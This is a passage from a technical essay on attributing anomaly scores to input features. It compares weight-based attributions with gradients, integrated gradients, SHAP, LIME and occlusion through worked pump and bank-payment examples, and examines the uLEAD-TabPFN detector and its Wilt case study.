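Many researchers keep only the absolute values of attributions, but Morasso and colleagues criticise this because the sign can carry useful information. In their example, a model distinguishes Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, and a doctor would want to know whether the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region, pushed the prediction towards disease or away from it. An engineer who needs a ranking can sort the contributions by absolute size and still report their signs. Listing each feature's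 deviation from its average separately also helps, because a below-average value doesn't always lower the score.

### Rotating the latent space

Explaining a squared-length score through the latent values depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. An example is saying that the pump's whole score came from z₁.

Rotating the pump's latent space by 45 degrees changes z from (1, 0) to about (0.71, −0.71). Both squares are now 0.5, so the score is still 1, but each latent value accounts for half of it. The features' contributions remain 2, −1 and 0. A rotation R replaces W with RW. Since RᵀR is the identity matrix, (RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀW, so M and every contribution calculated from it stay the same.

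The rules based on absolute weights lack this property. The rotation changes the absolute-weights attributions from 1, 1 and 0 to 0.71 for all three features. The flow goes from no attribution to a tie for first, although the model's score for every possible reading is unchanged.

Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, study encoders that make the latent values uncorrelated, with unit variance. Infinitely many matrices do this for the same data, differing only by a rotation. One version puts as much of the variation as possible into the first few latent values, while another keeps each latent value as close as possible to one feature. Garthwaite and Koch use the second version, whose squared latent values can serve as feature contributions because each latent value stays close to one feature. *AP-OOD* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, also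 notes that the eigenvectors are only one possible set of directions for writing a Mahalanobis distance as a sum of squares.

Kunin and colleagues show that the latent values of two equally good linear autoencoders may differ by any invertible linear map, which can stretch or skew the latent space as well as rotate it.

For the pump, replacing z₁ with z₁ + z₂ is a map of this kind. The new first latent value is temperature plus flow, and this reading still has latent values of (1, 0) and a score of 1. But the contributions are now 2, 0 and −1. Two equally good autoencoders can therefore give the same score even though pressure reduces it in one and flow reduces it in the other.

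L2 regularisation, a common training option, removes most of this freedom by penalising the squared weights of the encoder and decoder with strength λ. Kunin and colleagues prove that only rotations and reflections then remain, provided the data vary by a different amount along each principal axis. At the minimum, M depends only on the data and λ, so all fully trained encoders give the same contributions to a squared-length score.

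The contributions still depend on λ. The penalty shrinks the weights along every axis, most where the data vary least, and removes any axis whose variation is below λ. This could matter for the pump, because broken correlations show up along the axes where normal data vary little.

Kunin and colleagues began this work after Plaut reported recovering PCA's axes from a trained linear autoencoder, which should have been impossible without regularisation. They found that Plaut's code used L2 regularisation. In their own test on images of handwritten digits, they recovered the axes by applying a singular value decomposition to the decoder, but only when they penalised the encoder and decoder separately rather than penalising the product of the two matrices.

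Developers who want to explain scores through latent values can use this decomposition to obtain a standard set of axes. Alternatively, they can penalise each latent value by a different amount. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) proves that the best solutions then differ only by reflections, which can reverse the sign of a latent value but do not change its square.

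A reconstruction-error score avoids the problem without regularisation because it depends only on the product of the encoder and decoder, which is the same for every optimal linear autoencoder. A linear score also avoids it if its weights adjust to the new latent values, because Wᵀv then stays the same.

These results do not establish how much the attributions from Lu and colleagues' detector depend on the random seed. They train its encoder without an L2 penalty, but they train it to make each latent value predictable from the others, which may rule out some of the alternatives. They already run the detector with five random seeds to measure its accuracy, and comparing the attributions from those runs would show how much they vary with the seed.

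## How the result compares with gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP

Integrated gradients and SHAP give the same numbers as the read-off attribution when the score is linear, and the same numbers as the equal split when the score is a squared length. Reading an attribution from the weights is therefore a faster and more exact way to get the same kind of explanation, and it has most of the same limits.

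### The formulas

Write f(x) for the score as a function of the features, x′ for the baseline and d = x − x′ for the deviations. For feature k, the methods calculate:

- *Gradient saliency:* |∂f/∂xₖ|, the size of the score's slope at x.
- *Gradient times input:* dₖ × ∂f/∂xₖ, the slope at x times the deviation. (The usual formula multiplies by xₖ, which is the same thing when the baseline is 0.)
- *Integrated gradients:* dₖ × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xₖ(x′ + αd) dα, the deviation times the average slope along the straight line from the baseline to x.
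- *Occlusion:* f(x) − f(x with xₖ set to x′ₖ), the drop in the score when the baseline value replaces the feature.
- *SHAP:* Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S)]. Here n is the number of features, the sum runs over every group S of the other features, and v(S) is the score when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values.
- *LIME:* the coefficient of feature k in the linear model g that minimises Σ π(x″)[f(x″) − g(x″)]² + Ω(g). The x″ are variations of x, π gives more weight to variations close to x, and Ω penalises complicated models.

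The fraction in the SHAP formula is the probability that exactly the features in S come before feature k in a random order. The SHAP value of feature k is therefore the change in the score when feature k switches from its baseline value to its actual value, averaged over all the orders in which the features could switch.

This version of SHAP switches each feature independently of the others. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, instead defines v(S) as the expected score given the known features and uses independent switching as an approximation.

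### Linear scores

The pump's linear score, 2z₁ + z₂, has effective weights of 2, −1 and 1, and the read-off contributions are 4, −1 and −1. The slope is constant, so its average along the path equals its value at x, and gradient times input and integrated gradients both give 4, −1 and −1. Setting the temperature to its average lowers the score by 4 whatever the pressure and flow are, so occlusion and SHAP also give 4 for the temperature. Gradient saliency gives only the absolute weights, 2, 1 and 1.

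LIME's linear model recovers the weights, 2, −1 and 1, if LIME adds random noise to the readings. It recovers the contributions if LIME instead switches each feature between its actual and baseline values. Both results are exact only without the penalty Ω.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves this equivalence for gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and two methods that pass contributions backwards through a network. It also proves the converse, that these methods correctly predict the effect of removing any group of features only if the model behaves linearly. In the paper's experiments, all the methods agreed on a shallow network that classified film reviews, because each word contributed to the network's output almost independently of the others.

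Their example of two investments shows why weights and contributions answer different questions. Over ten years, the first investment grows by a factor of 1.05 and the second by a factor of 10. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should look at these weights and choose the second. But if the initial investments were $100,000 and $1,000, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000. (The paper misprints the last figure as $1,000.)

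For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP value as the feature's weight times its deviation from the mean. They give the starting value, to which these contributions are added, as the model's constant term b. The starting value should be the mean prediction, which equals b only when the weighted feature means sum to zero, as they do for standardised data. Otherwise, starting from b gives a total that differs from the model's prediction. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* notes that if the features are correlated, the version of SHAP that allows for correlations need not follow the formula.

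The methods agree by construction on a linear score, so running SHAP is not an independent check. It can reveal an arithmetic mistake, but if the weights are misleading for some purpose, the SHAP values will be misleading in the same way. Haufe and colleagues make a related criticism of gradient-based methods, several of which reduce to the weights when the model is linear.

### Squared-length scores

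In a linear score, as *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) points out, the contribution of one feature ignores the values of the others. In a squared-length score it does not. The pump's temperature contributes temperature × (temperature − pressure), so the same temperature contributes less when the pressure is also high. The methods now disagree:

| Method | Temperature | Pressure | Flow | Total |
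|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, with its sign | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| SHAP | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal split | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 0 | −4 | −1 | −5 |

Gradient times input gives twice the equal split because it uses the slope at the reading, while integrated gradients uses the average slope along the path from the baseline. The slope is 0 at the baseline and grows steadily, so its average is half its final value. Integrated gradients and SHAP both still match the equal split if the engineer chooses another baseline, such as the full-load reading.

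SHAP requires the score for every group of features, with the rest set to average:

| Features with their actual values | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Temperature | 4 |
| Pressure | 2 |
| Flow | 1 |
| Temperature and pressure | 2 |
| Temperature and flow | 5 |
| Pressure and flow | 1 |
| All three | 1 |

In a third of the orders, the temperature switches first and adds 4 points. In a sixth, only the pressure switches before it, and it adds 2 − 2 = 0 points. In another sixth, only the flow switches before it, and it adds 5 − 1 = 4 points. In the remaining third, it switches last and adds 1 − 1 = 0 points. Its SHAP value is therefore 4/3 + 0 + 4/6 + 0 = 2.

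Occlusion uses only the last of these cases, so it assigns 0 to the temperature. The SHAP value of 2 is an average that also covers a pump with normal pressure, but this pump's pressure is above normal.

Ancona and colleagues observed the same difference in an image classifier. When they blanked out pixels in order of attributed importance, occlusion's ranking lowered the output faster at first, but the ranking from integrated gradients did better after about 20 pixels. They concluded that occlusion is better at describing the effect of features in isolation, and integrated gradients at describing their joint effect.

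LIME's attributions depend on how heavily it weights nearby inputs. Suppose it has no penalty and switches the pump's features between their actual and average values. If all eight combinations have equal weight, the attributions are 2, −1 and 0. If each feature set to its average divides a combination's weight by three, they are 1, −2.5 and −0.5. As the weighting becomes more local, the attributions approach those from occlusion. Lundberg and Lee prove that one weighting always produces Shapley values, and KernelSHAP uses it. They criticise LIME for choosing its weighting by rule of thumb.

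### Shapley values for outlier scores

SHAP would match the equal split whatever the pump's numbers were. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser prove the match for the squared Mahalanobis distance, and the same algebra applies to other squared-length scores. When a feature switches to its actual value, the score changes by the feature's own squared term plus its products with the features that have already switched. In a random order, any other feature has already switched half the time, so on average each feature gets half of each product it appears in.

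For each feature, the result replaces a sum over 2ⁿ⁻¹ groups with a sum of n terms. Like all Shapley values, the contributions have three properties: they add up to the score, two features with the same effect on every group get the same contribution, and a feature's contribution cannot fall if its effect on every group stays the same or rises. When the mean replaces absent features, no other way of dividing the score has all three properties.

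They tried the method on 11 measurements of 245 cars from the website of the television programme *Top Gear*. Fuel economy contributed most for the three most unusual cars, which were hybrids. Acceleration contributed most for the Ssangyong Rodius, which revealed an obvious error in the data, where its acceleration was recorded as 0.

A smaller example, with five features that have means of 0, variances of 1 and correlations of 0.9, is less reassuring. The observed values are 0, 1, 2, 2.2 and 2.5. The score is 44.90, well above the threshold of 15.09, and the contributions are 0, −5.07, 9.87, 15.26 and 24.84. Like the pump's stuck thermometer, the first feature has a contribution of 0 because it equals its mean, although three of the others are at 2 or more. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser also propose an algorithm that measures how far values are from what one would expect given the unsuspicious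 features. It flags the first two features instead, with contributions of 34.89 and 7.07. Nobody altered any particular value in this example, so we cannot tell from it which explanation is right.

*Robust Covariance Estimation and Explainable Outlier Detection for Matrix-Valued Data* (Mayrhofer, Radojičić and Filzmoser, 2024) extends the method to observations that are tables. For a pump whose sensors report every hour, the contributions could show which sensor, hour or single reading was unusual.

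### Exactness, cost and manipulation

A read-off attribution has no sampling error and takes little compute, even with many features. In general, exact Shapley values require an average over every group of features, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains. The pump has 8 such groups, but a machine with 30 sensors has more than a billion.

Other models share this advantage. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) explains that when nothing is known about a model's structure, Shapley values have to be estimated unless there are only a few features, whereas known structure can make an exact calculation feasible. Exact methods exist for decision trees, for example. The advantage over integrated gradients is smaller still, because that method, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, needs only a few gradient calculations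 per explanation. For a squared-length score, one gradient taken halfway between the baseline and the input gives the exact answer.

Resistance to manipulation matters more when the person who wants the explanation does not trust the developer. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a developer could hide a discriminatory model from an auditor who uses these methods. The artificial records that LIME and SHAP feed to a model often look quite unlike real data, and Slack and colleagues trained a random forest to recognise them. Their model decided purely by race or gender on records that looked real and used a harmless rule on the others, so the explanations made it look innocent.

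This trick does not work on a read-off attribution, which uses no artificial records for a model to detect. But the auditor needs the formula for the whole score, because a developer who publishes W but keeps the scoring step private could hide the switch there. The auditor must also confirm that the published weights are the ones in use.

Removing sampling error does not by itself make an attribution trustworthy. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* reports that even exactly computed SHAP scores can mislead about the relative influence of features in some models.

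### What contributions cannot reveal about flexible models

The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues on flexible models applies to both integrated gradients and SHAP. Both methods satisfy completeness, and when a model is a sum of functions of single features, both compute each feature's attribution from that feature's function alone. The theorem limits what these attributions can show about how a model would respond to a change in its input.

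Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the score would rise or fall if the temperature rose slightly, and can see only the attribution. Let the sensitivity be the probability of recognising a rising score, in the worst case over all models whose score rises. Let the specificity be the same for a falling score. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The engineer could do as well by tossing a coin, which has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5.

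The theorem has two main conditions. The baseline must include values outside the small range around the input that the engineer is asking about, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with any piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. By completeness, the feature's attribution must equal the score at the input minus the score at the baseline. Suppose two models have the same scores at both points, but one model's score rises steadily between them, while the other's rises above its final value and is falling by the time it reaches the input. Their attributions are identical, but their slopes at the input have opposite signs.

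A linear model cannot overshoot because a feature's effect per unit of change is the same everywhere. Dividing a feature's contribution by its deviation from the baseline gives its weight, which predicts the effect of any change in that feature. In the pump's linear score, the flow has a contribution of −1 and a deviation of −1, so its weight is 1 and raising the flow would raise the score. If a feature is at the baseline, its contribution and deviation are both 0 and the division fails, but the engineer can look up the weight.

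A squared-length score also fails the richness condition, but contributions to it can still mislead. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of the score x₁ − x₂² for a person with x₂ = 4. If x₂ is uniformly distributed from 2 to 5 in the reference data, the Shapley value of x₂ is −3. If the range is 2 to 8, it is 12. The slope with respect to x₂ is −8 in both cases, so raising x₂ slightly would lower the score even when the Shapley value is positive. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for simple curves such as ax² − x, with the coefficient a chosen at random, some baselines give the attribution and the slope opposite signs at least a quarter of the time.

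For the pump, contributions from the average baseline happen to be a safe guide to the slope, because dividing each one by its deviation gives exactly half the slope. The full-load baseline is misleading because the flow's contribution and deviation are then both −1, which suggests that raising the flow would raise the score, although the slope at this reading is 0. An engineer who has the weights can calculate the slope directly as 2Md, and can find the score after any larger change by evaluating the formula once more.

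Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attribution methods do better on trained networks than in the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case, both at predicting the direction of a change and at finding features the model was insensitive to. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, perhaps because those networks were simpler, but no method did well on the images.

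SHAP satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, but the theorem limits what users can infer from the resulting attributions. Sarpong and Commey later described the theorem inaccurately, as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that failure on highly flexible models is unsurprising. It proves that per-feature attributions can also fail for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes attributing the score to groups of features instead. This resembles the advice to report the pump's products separately. The paper also criticizes Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear way forward. That seems unfair, since they recommend querying the model directly and prove that this works for one of their tasks.

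*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are so strongly correlated that equally good models rank them differently. A ranking that correctly describes each model has to change from one model to the next. The result requires only that such competing models exist, however flexible they are, so linear models are not generally exempt.

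## When the score is not linear in the latent space

Attributions can be read from the encoder's weights when the score is a weighted sum or a squared length, because the formula that turns latent values into a score is short and fully known. In uLEAD-TabPFN, the detector by Lu and colleagues, that formula contains a large pre-trained network. Features then affect the score in ways that W does not describe, so an attribution based only on W can credit the wrong feature.

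### How uLEAD-TabPFN calculates a score

The detector looks for broken relationships between the values in a record. It standardises the record and encodes it linearly, with one latent value per feature up to a maximum of 100. It then uses TabPFN, a pretrained network, to predict each latent value from all the others. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that TabPFN was trained on more than 100 million synthetic data sets. TabPFN's weights stay frozen. The detector adapts it to a particular table by giving it up to 500 normal records as input, along with the record to be scored.

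Normal records do not follow these predictions perfectly, so a small additional network for each latent value predicts the variance of the error. It also works from the other latent values. With μⱼ for the prediction of zⱼ, σⱼ² for the predicted variance and p for the number of latent values, the score is

s = (1/p) Σⱼ (zⱼ − μⱼ)² / σⱼ².

The detector's ROC-AUC (the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal record) averaged 80.8% across the 57 data sets of the ADBench benchmark. That was third among 26 detectors, the best of which averaged 81.5%. The detector ranked first on data sets with more than 20 features and seventh on those with fewer.

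### What the encoder's weights leave out

Row j of W describes exactly how zⱼ depends on the features. But the score uses the residual, zⱼ − μⱼ, and TabPFN calculates μⱼ from the other latent values, which depend on the same features. By the chain rule, the slope of the residual with respect to feature k is

Wⱼₖ − Σₗ (∂μⱼ/∂zₗ) Wₗₖ,

where the sum runs over every latent value except zⱼ. An attribution that takes only row j of W keeps the first term and drops the sum. The dropped part depends on how strongly the prediction of zⱼ responds to each other latent value, which can change from record to record.

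Suppose the bank uses only the amount and the distance, and encodes them as z₁ = amount + distance and z₂ = amount. In ordinary payments the distance is independent of the amount and averages 0, so the best prediction of z₁ from z₂ is z₂ itself. The residual, z₁ − z₂, is therefore the distance alone, even though row 1 of W gives both features a weight of 1. For a payment with an amount of 3 and a distance of 2, z₁ is 5, the prediction is 3 and the residual is 2. If the amount were 30, the residual would still be 2.

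A feature can also affect the score through a latent value in which its weight is 0. The detector also predicts z₂ from z₁, and if both features follow a standard normal distribution, the best prediction is half of z₁, or 2.5. The residual is 0.5, half the difference between the amount and the distance. The distance therefore affects this residual as strongly as the amount does, even though its weight in row 2 of W is 0. So a feature's weights rule it out only if they are 0 in every latent value, as they were for the hour of day in the bank's original encoder.

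The variances of the two residuals are 1 and 0.5, so the score is ½ × (2²/1 + 0.5²/0.5) = 2.25. A clerk who treated the predictions as fixed numbers would calculate from W that the score rises by 3 per unit of amount and by 2 per unit of distance. The true slopes are 0.5 and 1.5, so the clerk would overstate the effect of the amount sixfold and rank the two features in the wrong order.

The phrase "latent contribution" causes part of the confusion, because it suggests that z₁ contributed the 2 points, out of 2.25, that come from the first residual. A large residual means only that z₁ and z₂ do not fit together, and either could be at fault. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, describe the same problem for detectors that score a record by its reconstruction error. A healthy feature can have a large reconstruction error because a feature that normally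 moves with it has gone wrong.

The variance networks add another route. Suppose customers who make large purchases also tend to travel more, so that the distance varies more at high amounts. A residual of 2 adds 4 to the sum if the predicted variance is 1, but only 1 if it is 4. The amount then affects the score even though it cancels out of the residual. To account for this, the slope of the score needs a further term for each latent value,

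−(1/p) × (rⱼ²/σⱼ²) × Σₗ (∂ log σⱼ²/∂zₗ) Wₗₖ,

where rⱼ is the residual. On average, the variance networks make a moderate difference to detection. Without them, the mean ROC-AUC over the 57 data sets fell from 80.8% to 79.2%.

An attribution can still be read off in one case, when the predictions are linear in the latent values and the variances are constant. The residuals are then (I − B)Wd, where d is again the deviation from the average and B holds the coefficients for predicting each latent value from the others, with zeros on the diagonal. The score is a squared length, with (I − B)W in place of W and each row divided by σⱼ√p, so the equal split applies as before. The bank's example meets these conditions. The rows of (I − B)W are (0, 1) and (0.5, −0.5), and the equal split attributes 0.75 points to the amount and 1.5 to the distance.

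Developers could fit linear regressions between the latent values of normal records and use them to explain the scores. This would be reasonable if the linear version gave nearly the same scores as the detector, but Lu and colleagues did not try it. When they replaced TabPFN with a simpler predictor, a decision tree, the mean ROC-AUC fell to 76.9%.

### The Wilt case study

Lu and colleagues illustrate their attributions with Wilt, a data set of 4,819 records from satellite and aerial-style imagery in which the 257 anomalies are diseased trees. Their detector reached a ROC-AUC of 97.5% on it, while most of the others stayed below 75%. The most anomalous record is the one whose attributions failed the sum check earlier. Its score was 75.36, its five latent contributions were 41.5, 43.8, 39.3, 7 and 32.9, and its features had these attributions:

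| Feature | Meaning | Standardised value | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLCM_Pan | Image texture | 2.50 | 5.18 |
| Mean_G | Green reflectance | 0.27 | 3.65 |
| Mean_R | Red reflectance | 3.71 | 3.98 |
| Mean_NIR | Near-infrared reflectance | 0.13 | 6.19 |
| SD_Pan | Variation in brightness | −1.51 | 5.24 |

The attributions add up to only 24.2, and they do little to separate the features, since the largest is 1.7 times the smallest. The case study gives no formula for getting from the latent contributions to these numbers, and the detector's published algorithm ends with the score. The case study also doesn't test whether the attributions are faithful, for example by changing a feature and recalculating the score.

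The latent contributions may fail to average to the score because they are negative log-likelihoods, which include the logarithm of the variance. Lu and colleagues use this term to train the variance networks but leave it out of the score. The case study does not confirm this explanation, and even if it is correct, it would not supply the missing formula.

If the attributions came from W alone, the omitted terms were probably large. Lu and colleagues measured how well TabPFN could predict each variable from the others, using R², the share of the variance that the predictions explain. The average R² was 0.649 for the original features and 0.991 for the latent values. An R² of 0.991 leaves 0.009 of the variance unexplained, so a typical residual is about 0.095 (the square root of 0.009) times the latent value's standard deviation. The prediction therefore changes almost exactly as the latent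 value does from one record to another, which means the terms that W leaves out must cancel most of the variation that W describes. However, the average doesn't give the slopes for this particular record, and the omitted terms could be small for some features.

The developers want a high R², so they train the encoder to minimise the prediction errors, with a smaller penalty for failing to reconstruct the features. An encoder can make latent values predictable by putting the same features into several of them. In the bank's example, neither feature predicts the other, but each latent value explains half the variance of the other because both contain the amount. This kind of overlap also makes a single row of W misleading.

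Overlap could also explain why four of the five latent contributions are so similar. If two latent values are nearly always equal, each predicts the other poorly in a record where they differ, and the detector counts one discrepancy twice. The four large contributions on Wilt may all come from the same broken relationship. An attribution would then need to describe the combination of features behind that relationship, and that combination need not resemble any of the four rows of W.

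Lu and colleagues report that brightness variation and near-infrared reflectance typically had the largest attributions among high-scoring anomalies. Diseased trees may well share those features, but the published pattern does not distinguish that explanation from an effect of the attribution rule. A rule that multiplied each latent contribution by the absolute weights would tend to rank features similarly for every record with several large contributions, because the features with the largest weights overall would come first.

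### What the attribution might still show

Near-infrared reflectance has the highest attribution, although its value is ordinary (higher than in 53% of records). Lu and colleagues argue that a feature can break a relationship with other features without having an extreme value, as the pump's stuck thermometer did.

This shows only that a high attribution to near-infrared reflectance could be right. A feature with an ordinary value may break a relationship, or it may just have large weights in the affected latent values. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the predictions respond to near-infrared reflectance, and W does not contain that information.

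The attributions can be read more modestly, as a list of the features that feed the latent values with large residuals. Someone with hundreds of features might use this list to decide where to look first. But the list can omit a feature that matters, as row 2 of the bank's encoder omits the distance. With five features that all have similar attributions, the list narrows the search very little.

### Explaining the whole score

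A developer can fix this by treating the encoder, TabPFN, the variance networks and the final average as one function of the features, then explaining that function by differentiating it or calculating its Shapley values. Both are post-hoc methods, which Lu and colleagues said their detector did not need.

It matters that the method explains the score and not TabPFN's predictions. Idé and Abe object that LIME and Shapley values ignore a prediction's error. The objection also covers integrated gradients, and it holds even if one first subtracts the observed value, because in their setting that value does not depend on the inputs. In uLEAD-TabPFN, zⱼ and its prediction both depend on the features, and the score squares the difference between them, so a method applied to the whole score takes the error into account.

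**Gradients.** The missing slopes can be computed. *GIT-BO* (2025), a method for optimising systems with many adjustable inputs, gets the gradient of TabPFN's mean prediction with respect to its inputs from a single backward pass. It uses these gradients to find the directions in which the prediction changes most. The same calculation would give ∂μⱼ/∂zₗ for the detector, and the variance networks are small enough to differentiate easily. However, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* explains that TabPFN by default averages several predictions made from slightly altered inputs. The gradient has to come from the same average that the detector uses, or it will be the gradient of a different score.

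Because the encoder is linear, a developer who has the slope of the whole score with respect to each latent value can still multiply by Wᵀ to get the exact slopes for the features. In the bank's example, the slopes for z₁ and z₂ are 1.5 and −1. The amount appears in both, so its slope is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The distance appears only in z₁, so its slope is 1.5. Raising z₂ would lower the score, even though the second residual adds to it.

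The slopes for integrated gradients can also be computed in the latent space, because a linear encoder maps the straight line from the baseline to the record onto another straight line. The developer can average the latent slopes along that line, convert them to feature slopes with Wᵀ, and multiply each feature slope by that feature's deviation. For the payment, the average latent slopes are 0.75 and −0.5, so the amount contributes (0.75 − 0.5) × 3 = 0.75 and the distance contributes 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. These add up to 2.25, the full score.

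There is some evidence that integrated gradients work well for anomaly detectors. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (Sipple and Youssef, 2022) compared them with SHAP and LIME on faults in a building's ventilation unit and an aircraft engine. Technicians had marked the measurements relevant to each fault, and the labels divided the blame equally among them. Integrated gradients came significantly closer to the labels than the other two methods. The study used a different detector, and its labels reflect what technicians needed for a diagnosis, so it supports the method's usefulness more than its faithfulness to uLEAD-TabPFN. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* uses a related approach for models whose variance depends on the inputs, as uLEAD-TabPFN's does.

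Sipple and Youssef use the normal record closest to the anomaly as the baseline. If the data form several clusters, they draw candidates from each to include rare but normal ways of operating. Their reasoning suits uLEAD-TabPFN, because the average record may itself break a curved relationship and have a high score. The 500 normal records that TabPFN uses are convenient candidates, provided the developer chooses one with a low score. But the choice of baseline can still change the attribution. In one of Sipple and Youssef's examples, an anomaly is equally far from two clusters, and the cluster that supplies the baseline determines whether the first or the second feature receives all the attribution.

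**Shapley values.** SHAP uses artificial records that mix the input with the baseline. Mixing can break relationships that hold in both, which is a problem when the detector looks for broken relationships. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) criticizes many attribution methods on these grounds, because they treat features as independent and so are less reliable when a system's sensors depend on each other. Even in the bank's small example, replacing the amount of 3 with the average raises the score from 2.25 to 3.

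Takeishi and Kawahara propose a version of Shapley values for anomaly scores. They score a group of features by holding it at its actual values and adjusting the other features to make the anomaly score as low as possible while staying close to the original record. The result measures how anomalous the group remains after the other features have been adjusted to fit it. The method works with any detector whose gradient is available. To save computation, they solve the minimisation only with no features fixed and with each feature fixed alone, then average these solutions to approximate those for larger groups.

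For the payment, the lowest score with the amount held at 3 is 1.5, at a distance of 1. With the distance held at 2, the lowest score is 2, at an amount of 2. If both can vary, the lowest score is 0. Without the penalty that keeps the adjusted record close to the original, the Shapley values are 0.875 for the amount and 1.375 for the distance.

Another option is to fill in absent features with the values expected given the known ones. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* uses TabPFN itself for this, because TabPFN can handle each group of features without retraining. Takeishi and Kawahara doubt that such expectations are realistic for anomalies, because the known values may already be unlike anything in the data. The resulting attributions can also credit a feature the detector ignores, as happened with body mass index in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

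**Resetting one feature.** The simplest check is occlusion, which resets each feature in turn and reruns the detector. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) ranks sensors by how poorly the model predicts each one, but also replaces each sensor's past readings with their median and recalculates the whole score. According to the paper, this describes the model's response, which may not match the effect of a physical intervention.

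The table compares these methods for the payment with an amount of 3 and a distance of 2. The first row multiplies the latent contributions, 2 and 0.25, by the absolute weights.

| Method | Amount | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute weights | 2.25 | 2 | 4.25 |
| Integrated gradients or SHAP, average baseline | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Takeishi and Kawahara, without the penalty | 0.875 | 1.375 | 2.25 |
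| Drop in score after resetting one feature | −0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |

The two methods that divide the whole score both attribute more of it to the distance, while the rule based on weights ranks the amount first. Resetting the distance to its average removes the first residual but enlarges the second, so the score stays at 2.25. A clerk can use this row to check whether a shorter distance would have cleared the payment, but not to conclude that the distance was irrelevant to how the score came about.

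Completeness does not guarantee that the other attributions show how small changes in the input affect the score. TabPFN is flexible enough that the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues probably applies, so the clerk should use the gradient or run the detector again to measure those effects. For the projection-based detector, Diop provides both the gradient of the whole score and the attributions read from the weights.

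### The cost of the repair

Post-hoc methods can be slow with models like TabPFN. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that KernelSHAP took 610 seconds on such a model, while a version trained to produce approximate Shapley values along with its predictions took 0.06 seconds. Its values closely matched KernelSHAP's, with an R² of 0.963. But they explain individual predictions, and uLEAD-TabPFN squares the errors of many predictions and divides them by variances, so simply adding up the predictions' Shapley values would not explain its score.

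The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of features. Wilt has five features, which form 32 groups, and each score requires five predictions, one per feature. Exact SHAP values with one baseline would take 160 predictions, and resetting each feature once would take 25. With 100 features, the sampling rule that Takeishi and Kawahara use would require 2,248 groups and about 225,000 predictions, in addition to the minimisations. Integrated gradients with 50 points along the line would need 5,000 predictions and their gradients, so they are more practical for tables with many features.

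## When the encoder is not truly linear

A model with a linear encoder can still be nonlinear in the original features, such as amounts or temperatures. Developers usually transform the data before it reaches W, and some add a threshold afterwards. An attribution read from W then describes the transformed inputs, which cannot always be converted back into the original features.

### Steps that break linearity

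Fixed standardisation is harmless, because it is the same for every record and only changes the values of W and b. The steps in this table need more care:

| Step | Effect on the attribution | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Log or rank transform | The effect of one raw unit depends on the feature's value | Keep the contribution, but do not use the weight to predict the effect of a change |
| Clipping | Changes beyond the limit have no effect | Mark clipped values |
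| Imputation (filling in missing values) | The contribution comes from a value that nobody measured | Mark filled values; if other features determined the value, pass the contribution on to them |
| One-hot group (a 0-or-1 column for each category) | One feature's contribution is spread over several columns | Add up the columns |
| Normalisation by the record's own mean, total or spread | Every feature affects every normalised value | Include this step in the function to be explained |
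| Threshold | The weights apply only on one side of it | Check which side the input and the baseline are on |
| Embedding from another network | The inputs to W are not features | Trace the attribution through the other network as well |

A rank transform is a fixed function if it compares each payment with a stored set of training records. But if it ranks each payment among the others made that day, another customer's purchase can change the result, and no attribution to the payment's own features will show that influence.

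The individual weights in a one-hot group mean little on their own. Suppose the bank has a column for each type of shop. Exactly one of these columns is 1 for any input, so adding 1 to all of their weights and subtracting 1 from b leaves the encoder's output unchanged. The group's total contribution, measured from the average, also stays the same.

To find out whether an encoder E is linear in the raw features, choose a reference record r and two other records, p and q. If E is linear, then

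E(p + q − r) = E(p) + E(q) − E(r).

The test should start from the raw data, because a test on the processed table would miss the processing. It also helps to control which features p and q change. If they change different features, a log transform passes because it applies to each feature separately, so each feature's contribution remains well defined. If they change the same feature, the log transform fails. For example, with a reference amount of €100 and payments of €1,000 in both p and q, the base-10 logs give 3 + 3 − 2 = 4, but the combined amount is 1,000 + 1,000 − 100 = €1,900, whose log is 3.28.

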